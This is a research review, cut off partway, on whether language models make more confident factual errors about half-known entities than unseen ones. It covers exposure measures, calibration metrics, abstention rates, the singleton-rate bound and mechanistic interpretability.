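# Whether language models make more confident errors about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones

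## The claim and what would confirm it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People use these models to look up facts, and some of the answers are false but read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers usually call these false answers hallucinations. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known figure in deep learning, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They also asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, and the model declined to name a paper, replying that it had no reliable information about a specific one.

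Both replies appear in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of papers on the inner workings of models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. This suggests the wider claim that language models make more confident errors about half-known entities than about entities that were absent from their training text. An entity here is anything with a name, such as a person, a town or a book. Entity exposure is how often the training text mentions an entity, and fact exposure is how often it states one particular fact about that entity. A half-known entity has enough entity exposure for the model to recognise it, but too little fact exposure for the model to learn the fact.

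The Karpathy reply fits this description only loosely. The model had evidently learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, so its wrong title was plausible, but he is closer to famous than to half-known. One pair of names is also not enough to determine at what level of fame such errors are most common.

The rival view is that models make more errors about rarer entities. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, opens by stating as settled that models hallucinate most readily about entities they have never seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the rival view a theoretical basis. They show that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should hallucinate at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If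 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. They also note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often in the text, such as Einstein's birthday.

Recent measurements lean the same way. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists and made errors less often in all eight model settings when at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame. In one setting, the error rate fell from 10.87% to 5.11%. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) complicates this a little. Errors became rarer overall as subjects became more popular, but errors that drew on something the model had learned about the subject rose from 1% of cases in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular. The theory of Kalai and colleagues is based on counts of facts, not names, so it leaves open the disputed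 case, where the name is common but the fact is rare.

### Answering and declining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that holds conversations and follows instructions. Anthropic's researchers compared the two using an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they ran Claude 3.5 Haiku as a base model and gave it the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, it filled in pickleball. When they asked the assistant version which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

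The second reply is an abstention, meaning that it declines to answer or says the model does not know. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) separated abstentions from errors in a way that many later tests follow. Their question set, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each, and a grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Advice to look the answer up counts as not attempted. A wrong name followed by "I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect, so an incorrect reply is not necessarily a confident error.

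How often an assistant abstains depends heavily on what its developers reward. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is always the better policy under this scheme, and they propose stating a threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that estimated *p* correctly and answered only when it exceeded *t* would keep its error rate among answered questions below 1 − *t* for both obscure and famous entities. Half-known entities matter because recognising the name may lead the model to answer when its real chance of being right is low.

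### Three ways to read confidence

The most direct reading is answer probability, the probability that the model itself assigns to the words of its answer. A model produces text in small units called tokens, so for an answer *y* to a question *q* this is a product over the tokens:

$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

It has a known weakness: a fact that one can phrase in many ways has its probability spread over all the phrasings.

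Stated confidence is simpler to measure, because the tester asks the model for a percentage along with its answer. Some testers ask beforehand. *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers computing tasks, averaged five estimates of success that each model gave before attempting a task.

The third measure of confidence is agreement across samples. The tester asks the same question many times, with some randomness, and calculates the share of replies that give the most common answer. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and compared this measure with the confidence models stated as a percentage. The 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence. Agreement tracked accuracy more closely, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct.

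The same error can count as confident in a study that measures tone but not in one that measures agreement between repeated answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each reply was a bare date with no sign of doubt.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on familiar words to which a contract or manual gives a special meaning. Without the definition, models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither repetition nor stated confidence was a reliable sign of error. The questions concern word meanings, not facts about entities, but the two cases are similar enough to warrant caution about using either measure to detect errors about entities. In both, the item looks familiar but the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer.

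Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, just as it rains on 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. To measure departures from this, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the standard practice of sorting answers into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

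$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf is their average confidence.

Because ECE takes absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The calibration gap does, because it is average confidence minus accuracy over a whole group of questions. *Blind Spots* calls this difference overconfidence. The size of the gap never exceeds the ECE for the same group, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its ECE is 0.20, but its calibration gap is zero. For this report's question, the signed gap, computed separately for obscure, moderately familiar and famous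 entities, is more useful than ECE.

### Where a peak in the middle would come from

A confident error requires three things: the model answers, the answer is wrong, and the model is sure of it. The rate of confident errors therefore splits into three factors:

$$\text{confident errors per question} = a \times e \times s$$

The attempt rate *a* is the share of questions the model answers. The error per answer *e* is the share of those answers that are wrong, and *s* is the share of wrong answers that are confident. The product *a* × *e* × *s* is the share of all questions that get a confident wrong answer. This follows from the definitions and requires no assumption about how models work.

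As an entity becomes better known, *e* should fall, and the rival view says little more than this. The claim adds that *a* or *s* rises at the same time, and fast enough to outweigh the fall for a while. "Fast enough" has an exact meaning in proportional terms. Let *x* be exposure on a logarithmic scale, with one added to the count of mentions so that unseen entities have a place on it. Then

$$\frac{d\ln(aes)}{dx} = \frac{d\ln a}{dx} + \frac{d\ln s}{dx} + \frac{d\ln e}{dx}$$

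The third term is normally negative. Confident errors increase with exposure as long as the sum of the first two terms is larger than the size of the third. They peak where the two are equal, before the third term outweighs the others. Neither *a* nor *s* can exceed 1, so once a model answers nearly every question and is confident in nearly every answer, only *e* can change much. Any peak must therefore come before that point.

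An invented example shows the effect. None of the numbers in this table are measurements.

| Invented example | Unseen | Middling | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Error per answer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors that are confident | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confident errors per question | 4.8% | 15% | 2.4% |
| Confident errors per question if the model always answers | 47.5% | 25% | 2.5% |

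The model attempts six times as many answers about moderately familiar entities as about unseen ones, while its error rate per answer roughly halves, so confident errors triple. From moderately familiar to famous entities, attempts grow by slightly more than half and the error rate falls tenfold, so confident errors fall to about a sixth. If the model always answers, attempts don't grow with familiarity, and confident errors peak for unseen entities instead.

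The last row keeps errors per answer fixed, which probably understates the model's errors, since it would tend to do worse on the questions it used to decline. If all the extra answers were wrong, the figures would be about 50%, 35% and 5%, still highest for unseen entities. Confident errors from an always-answering model could peak in the middle only if a larger share of its errors were confident for middling entities than for unseen ones. In this example, that share would have to be at least 1.9 times as high.

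The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often models answer questions about unseen entities. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, a model makes more confident errors about unseen entities than about moderately familiar ones once it attempts about 32% of the questions about unseen entities. Real models fall both above and below that threshold. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked about terms and entities that do not exist, where any substantive answer is an error, and found error rates from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The Polish Bielik models that Brzezinka tested almost always answered, with two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

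The three factors also influence one another. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which checks descriptions of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave a matching description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained on roughly 31% and Gemma on under 3%. The error rates per answer were about 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma. Gemma's additional answers produced no more correct descriptions, so they raised *e* along with *a*.

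Attempt rates also change between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. A peak found in one model may therefore be absent from its successor solely because the attempt rate changed.

There are fewer direct measurements of *s*. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports one from question answering over documents. Models from six developers never abstained, and they stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). A share of one half looks modest by comparison, though the task is different and the result depends on the cut-off for "confident".

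### Four readings of the claim

Researchers who say that a model does worst on half-known entities may be referring to any of four measures. Error per question is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions, including those the model declined to answer. Error per answer divides by only the questions it answered. Confidence when wrong is how sure the model was of its wrong answers. The calibration gap is the difference between confidence and accuracy across all answers, right and wrong. The invented example needs confidence figures to distinguish these measures, so suppose that the model's average confidence is 60% in its wrong answers and 90% in its right ones, whatever the entity.

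| Invented example, continued | Unseen | Middling | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per question | 9.5% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Error per answer | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration gap, in percentage points | +56.5 | +25 | −6.5 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all replies that are not correct | 9.5% | 43% | 49% |

The same model, answering the same questions, does worst on moderately familiar entities by the measure in the first row and on unseen entities by the measures in the second and fourth. The measure in the third row does not vary with familiarity.

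The last row is there because a prominent benchmark uses its measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong, partly correct and declined replies. This rate shows users how a model behaves when it lacks the answer. Across popularity groups, however, it can keep rising up to the most famous entities, because the denominator excludes correct answers and the few remaining failures are mostly attempted answers rather than declined replies.

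The choice of denominator changes the figures for real models just as much. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of questions wrongly and Claude 3 Haiku 19.6%. But Claude 3 Haiku declined three questions in four, so as a share of the questions each model answered, the error rates were about 91% and 79%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The model was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions. That is about 24% of its answers, leaving partly correct ones aside, and about 69% of the replies that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest figure on this last measure, 4%, because it almost always declines to answer when it does not know. Two current models that differ this much in their readiness to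 answer could well produce different curves from the same set of entities.

The narrow claim, that models make more confident errors about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones, requires only that confident errors rise at the obscure end. A true peak also requires them to fall towards the famous end, which hardly anyone disputes. To confirm either, a study would have to test one model on entities of increasing exposure, starting with unseen ones, using a proxy for exposure such as Wikipedia page views. It would also have to report attempts, errors and confidence separately at each level. The evidence would count against the claim if confident errors per question fell steadily with exposure even in models that usually decline to answer questions about unknown names. In a model that always answers, a steady fall would mean only that its confidence had not risen fast enough to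 offset its better knowledge.

The mix of question types also has to be the same at each level of familiarity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four assistant models about invented entities and found that the type of fact strongly predicted whether a model made up an answer or declined, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. If the questions about obscure people were mostly about one type of fact and those about celebrities about another, part of any curve would come from the question types rather than familiarity. Selecting questions for difficulty can also distort the results. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four trial replies from OpenAI's models was wrong, which removes many of the easy questions about famous entities and so understates how much fame reduces errors.

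## How exposure is measured and how errors fall as it rises

To compare errors at different levels of fame, researchers need a measure of how often each entity appeared in a model's training text. They cannot count this for most commercial models because the developers keep that text private. Instead, they either use a public statistic that should rise with exposure or study one of the few models whose training text anyone can search. They also have no standard line between rare and common. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed research on rarely stated knowledge and found no single agreed definition of it.

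### Public stand-ins for exposure

Researchers usually estimate a model's exposure to an entity from the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, chose monthly page views because they are easy to obtain, whereas counting entities in billions of words takes enormous computing power and can give noisy results. However, page views measure what people read, which may not match how often an entity appears in the text a model learns from. For example, a television series can send a million readers to the page of a minor historical figure without changing the text that a developer collected the year before.

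Other statistics also have faults. The number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on an entity is steadier than page views, but volunteers and programs create some articles in bulk across many languages, and the number is a weak indicator of how much English text mentions the entity. Citation counts suit scientists, but citation habits differ so much between fields that a middling biologist can have more citations than a leading mathematician. EntityQuestions, an older question set, used the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks to an entity. Wikipedia's style guidelines recommend linking only the first mention in an article, so an article that names a team fifty times may add only one link.

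All of these statistics except citations also require a Wikipedia page, which many of the things people ask about lack. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took 7,917 entities from one million real chatbot conversations and found that 52% had no Wikipedia page. It estimated how rare each entity was from the perplexity of its name, without surrounding text, under the model Llama-3-8B. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a text, so an unusual name scores high. This is a rough guide, because a name made of ordinary words can be easy to predict even if hardly anyone has written about the thing it names.

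Zhao and colleagues also dropped every entity for which a web search returned no usable page, because they needed pages to check the answers against. This removed the names most likely to be absent from a model's training text.

### Counting mentions in the training text

When the training text is public, researchers can search it directly. Infini-gram, a widely used tool, counts exact sequences of words in very large collections of text, but these counts only approximate how often an entity is mentioned. Writers refer to the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", and a search for the full name misses all of these. A search for "Buffalo" also returns mentions of the city and the animal.

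In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues labelled the entities mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, and trained 12 small models on the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own links, a program that uses context to identify what an ambiguous name such as "Buffalo" refers to, and another that links words such as "he" or "the team" back to a name. For 1,000 entities, they compared searches by label with searches by text, using a language model to judge whether a sample of the retrieved passages was really about the entity.

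Searching by label found more correct passages than the alternative method for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the alternative. As the searches returned more passages, at least 97% of those found by label were still correct. That share fell to 84% for a search on the full name, which approximates Infini-gram, and to 27% for a search that included every alias and ignored capitalization. Adding aliases finds some missed mentions, but it returns far more passages about something else.

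He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, searched Dolma, an 11-terabyte open collection of text used to train the OLMo models, for every known name of each entity and summed the matches. About two thirds of the entities had fewer than 1,000 matches, and about 5% had more than 100,000. These counts probably overstate the exposure of people with common names, because the count for an obscure footballer called John Smith would include mentions of every other John Smith.

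This overcounting could produce a false peak in errors at moderate familiarity. Obscure people who share names with others may be counted as moderately familiar, so the errors a model makes because it has no information about them would be counted in the wrong group. Page views avoid this problem because each page belongs to one entity.

### A common name and a rare fact

Even a perfect count of mentions measures only entity exposure. Suppose a footballer's name appears 5,000 times in the training text, nearly always in match reports, and a single club profile gives his birthplace. His entity exposure is 5,000, but the fact exposure of his birthplace is 1. He would count as fairly well known by any measure based on his name, yet the model has had only one chance to learn where he was born.

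According to Badhe and colleagues, each passage in pretraining shifts the model's internal settings slightly to make that passage more probable. The expected shift due to one fact is proportional to that fact's share of the text, and later passages can undo it. The match reports therefore strengthen the link between the footballer's name and football, while only one passage links the name to a town. They add that, for a rare fact, a model can often do better in training by predicting a common answer than the correct one. Asked for the birthplace, it might name a large city in the player's country.

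Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated exposure to a fact in real training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Labelling 2.1 terabytes of text for these counts took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The counts overstate exposure because a document can mention both without connecting them. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and a further 27% contained something relevant.

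Two simpler counts were also tested: the number of documents mentioning the entity in the question and the number mentioning the answer. Across all questions, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. A famous name usually predicts a correct answer because text about famous people states more facts about them, but it no longer predicts accuracy when the fact itself is rare.

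This finding matters for the claim about half-known entities because, if error per answer stays about the same as a name becomes more common but the fact remains rare, any increase in attempts or confidence produces more confident errors. Kandpal and colleagues measured neither attempts nor confidence, but they did show that error per answer can stop falling, and its fall was the only factor expected to offset those increases.

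Gottesman and colleagues later compared several measures of exposure for their largest model, which has 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer matched accuracy best, ahead of page views and of counts for either entity alone. Repetition does not guarantee learning, however, since during training the model lost some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in a stretch of text and gained some that had appeared only 1 to 10 times. It also did better on frequent facts when the text named both the subject and the answer instead of using pronouns or descriptions.

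### The founding results

Kandpal and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo and BLOOM families of open models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They showed each model four example questions with answers before each new question. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

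To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers measured how accurately people answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern for models.

A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence that exposure reduces errors. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was significantly less accurate than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did poorly and differed little. The second model also trained for 30% fewer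 steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this is unlikely to explain a large drop.

The second model's training data could still include documents that mentioned a question's entity but not the answer, so the experiment in effect made some well-known entities half-known, at least for the deleted facts. Kandpal and colleagues measured only accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a model that can decline to answer, and recording its refusals and confidence, would be close to a direct test of the claim.

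Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 types of fact, to include many more obscure subjects than earlier question sets did. Of the ten models they tested, the best, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo 20B answered 25% correctly overall and 16% of the least popular group. The correlation between a subject's popularity and accuracy was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for one of the smallest models.

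Some of the correct answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses. Accuracy on questions about countries was high at every level of popularity, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that models used clues in the names. For questions about colour, models often gave the most common answer, such as red. Models can therefore have a fairly low error rate on obscure entities when the answer is easy to guess.

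Neither study tests the disputed part of the curve. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because they thought a count of zero probably meant a labelling mistake, and PopQA draws its subjects from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Neither study therefore has a group of entities known to be unseen. Both also counted refusals as wrong answers. The tested models were mostly base models, which rarely refuse, so the results mainly show that error per answer falls as exposure rises, which supporters of the claim about half-known entities already accept.

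*WildHallucinations* comes closer, because many of its models did decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues asked 15 models for a paragraph on each entity, split the replies into factual claims, and had a program check each claim against web pages. All eight models compared on this point did worse on entities without Wikipedia pages. Models without web search also did markedly worse on entities whose names had high perplexity.

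These comparisons used a strict score, which counts a reply as a success only if every claim in it is correct and counts a refusal as a failure. Part of the fall in the score may therefore come from more refusals rather than more errors. A description can also fail when most of its claims are correct. For the 5,891 entities that the five best models all described, 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, but only 39.7% of its descriptions had every claim supported.

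Claude 3 Haiku was more accurate overall than GPT-3.5 because it refused to describe many of the entities that GPT-3.5 made errors about. It described 73% of all the entities, and 93.4% of its claims were supported, compared with 97% and 88.8% for GPT-3.5. On the 5,891 entities that both models described, 93.7% of each model's claims were supported. This implies that a little under three quarters of GPT-3.5's claims about the other entities it described were supported. About a fifth to a quarter of the claims that the checking program marked as unsupported were not mistakes.

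In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the 5,000 entities that Wikipedia mentions most often, sorted them into ten groups by frequency, and sampled 1,000, about 100 from each group. They asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce each entity, then used GPT-4 to list the factual statements in each reply and judge them. As frequency rose, hallucination rates fell in steps through three levels. They were lowest for the most frequent group, which accounted for over 85% of the mentions, and relatively high for most of the others. The rates showed no peak at middle frequencies, but the sample contained no obscure entities.

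### What later work adds

Later studies with open training text confirm the general trend. The largest model trained by Gottesman and colleagues answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in its training text. OLMo-2-1B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 13.9% and 74%. The relative gap between the two models is smaller on these common facts than on the whole set, which consists mostly of rare facts.

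He and colleagues found that the order of the names also matters. OLMo2-13B correctly accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The larger OLMo2-32B showed the same tendency on yes-or-no questions about marriages between a famous person and someone with fewer than 1,000 mentions. It recognised 71% of the marriages when the question began with the famous spouse, and 45% when it began with the other. Both orders test the same fact with the same exposure, so a count of how often the text states a fact is not enough to show whether a model can recall it when a question begins with a particular name.

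Recognition sometimes fell at the highest frequencies. With the famous spouse named first, OLMo2-32B recognised 75% of marriages when the other spouse had 10,000 to 100,000 mentions, but only 67% when both had more than 100,000. For siblings, the figures were 84% and 78%. Shared names may have inflated the highest mention counts. The test also used only true statements, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The higher scores for moderately familiar people could therefore reflect either better knowledge or a greater tendency to answer yes.

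### Why the middle moves

Each group of researchers has used a different measure of popularity and set its own boundaries between popularity bands. The labels head, torso and tail, used in question sets such as Head-to-Tail, therefore don't refer to fixed categories.

| Work | Measure | Rarest group | Most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents mentioning both the question's entity and the answer | 1 to 10 | Over 100,000 |
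| Mallen and colleagues | Monthly Wikipedia page views of the subject | The 4,000 least popular questions | Over 10,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Perplexity of the name | Around 100,000 | Under 10 |
| Li and colleagues | Mentions in Wikipedia | Last tenth of the top 5,000 | First tenth of the top 5,000 |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Passages mentioning both subject and answer | 1 to 10 | Over 1,000 |
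| He and colleagues | Matches for all of an entity's names in Dolma | Under 1,000 | Over 100,000 |

Studies can differ on whether the same entity is obscure or famous. Li and colleagues placed most of their entities in the long tail, yet all of them were among the 5,000 most mentioned in Wikipedia. Gottesman and colleagues put 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities in the torso and tail, which leaves about 20,000 of their 7 million for the head. If the two counts rank entities in roughly the same order, all of Li and colleagues' entities belong to Gottesman and colleagues' head.

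What counts as moderately familiar also depends on the choice of questions. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, so a typical one would count as easy in a set built like PopQA. Raw counts depend on the size of the collection too. Dolma contains several hundred times as much text as the Wikipedia collection used for LMEnt, so 500 mentions are not equivalent across the two.

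The model itself is probably the most important influence, since an entity that is only partly familiar to a small model may be very familiar to a large one. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views, while accuracy on less popular subjects hardly changed. They concluded that larger models can answer reliably about somewhat less popular subjects, but not about those far into the tail. Gottesman and colleagues, using models of up to 1 billion parameters, likewise found that size helped with facts stated in at least 100 passages but made little difference to rarer ones.

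Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The accuracy of BLOOM models on these items rose steadily with the logarithm of their size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave a model with more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, several million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The estimate assumes that nothing but size changes, so it applies only to those models and their training method.

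Averaging several models over fixed bands of mention counts can hide a peak. If confident errors peak at 1,000 mentions in one model and at 50,000 in another, the average may look nearly flat. Researchers should instead define the moderately familiar range separately for each model, as the range in which it recognises a name but usually lacks the fact being tested. They must then test recognition independently of the fact, because choosing entities that the model had answered questions about wrongly would automatically produce a high error rate.

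### What the singleton bound proves

Kalai and colleagues proved their bound for facts without a pattern under several assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the other questions, so everything else about a person gives no clue to their birthday. The training text contains no errors and states each fact in one fixed form, though it may include "I don't know" replies. The test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

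The singleton rate *sr* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, *N*. The denominator counts statements, not people. Suppose that a text gives 50 people's birthdays once each and 10 people's birthdays 20 times each. It contains 250 statements, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though 83% of the people appear only once. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error per question then satisfies

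$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely with the probability of those statements in the training text.

For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the model must answer at least 18% of questions incorrectly. With only 1 million examples, the third term would subtract about 12 points, making this minimum much lower. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum. With 100 million examples, some training method achieves an error rate of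 at most about 20.1%.

The errors in this proof come from facts that the model has never seen, not from facts it has seen once. The proof uses the facts seen once only to estimate how much the training data has missed. It builds on a method that Alan Turing devised, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. A model could remember every fact it had seen once and still reach the bound by guessing at the unseen ones. Real models also forget or never learn many facts that they have seen once, which adds further errors.

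The theorem does not predict a peak in errors at moderate familiarity, because it counts facts rather than names. The proof treats a celebrity's unpublished birthday the same as the birthday of a person whom no text mentions, since both are unseen questions. Its result is also a single average over all questions, weighted by how often they come up, so it does not show how errors vary between obscure and famous entities.

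The theorem does not rule out a peak in errors at moderate familiarity either. It allows for training text in which writers tend to give answers about familiar names and admit ignorance about unfamiliar ones. A calibrated model would do the same, and its errors could then concentrate on familiar names with missing facts. That pattern would come from the assumption about the text and not from the theorem. The theorem's guarantee also weakens as calibration gets worse. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a model that answered a fixed list of questions and declined all others would make no errors.

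### The exception in medical coding

One recent result appears to contradict the link between frequency and accuracy. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could match phrases in hospital discharge summaries to SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each medical concept a numeric code. They counted a code as hallucinated if it did not exist in the current US edition. When they marked the phrases in advance, 14% to 19% of the models' codes were hallucinated.

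The researchers measured frequency by using a commercial program to label the concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries. Rarer concepts led to slightly more invented codes, but the correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was only −0.04, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the exact phrase made no detectable difference.

The task differs from ordinary factual questions in ways that could explain much of this. Most of the errors were real codes for the wrong concept, which the calculation left out. With the phrases marked, Opus gave the correct code 45% of the time, a nonexistent code 14% of the time, and a real but wrong code the remaining 41% of the time. For GPT-5.2, the share of real but wrong codes was about 56%. These errors resemble the wrong answers in PopQA more closely than invented codes do, but Born and colleagues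 did not report how they varied with frequency.

The form of the answer also matters. A wrong birthday is still a real date, but one wrong digit usually turns a SNOMED code into a meaningless number. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, and in most settings it was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes. The hallucination rate therefore largely measures whether a model can reproduce a long string of digits exactly.

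Frequency in discharge summaries is also closer to entity exposure than to fact exposure. Doctors describe conditions and test results in words, so a concept can appear thousands of times without its SNOMED code. The phrases that most often led to invented codes included MCV, MCH and RDW, which are routine blood measurements. For MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code that was correct in LOINC, a different medical catalogue from the one specified in the prompt. The model evidently knew something about the measurement but did not produce its SNOMED code.

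A better test would count how often each code appears beside its concept in the models' training text, but that text is private. Born and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this frequency matters. They found that models invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09, and they suggest that codes for general concepts are better represented in training text. Their company sells a competing coding system, which is more relevant to their comparison of products than to these correlations.

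The blood measurements fit the description of half-known entities well because the terms are common, their codes are probably rare in text, and the models supplied false codes. But hallucinations did not increase with the frequency of the phrase, as they should have if the models generally invented more codes for familiar terms than for unfamiliar ones. The study is better evidence against using the frequency of a name to predict errors about a fact that seldom appears with it. This agrees with what Kandpal and colleagues found for questions with fewer than five relevant documents.

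## How recognising a name leads a model to answer

If models make more confident errors about half-known entities than about unseen ones, the most likely reason is that they attempt more answers about names they recognise. Researchers have found signals inside models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they also found evidence that recognising a name suppresses a default tendency to decline to answer.

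### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as "this is about sport", that the model seems to represent as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more active the feature is.

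The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because models represent more properties than they have numbers and so mix several properties in each one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It describes the list *x* by a much longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild *x*:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

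Here *d<sub>j</sub>* is the direction of feature *j*, *a<sub>j</sub>* is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. The training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the number of active features. Researchers then label a feature after reading the texts that activate it, so the label is their interpretation.

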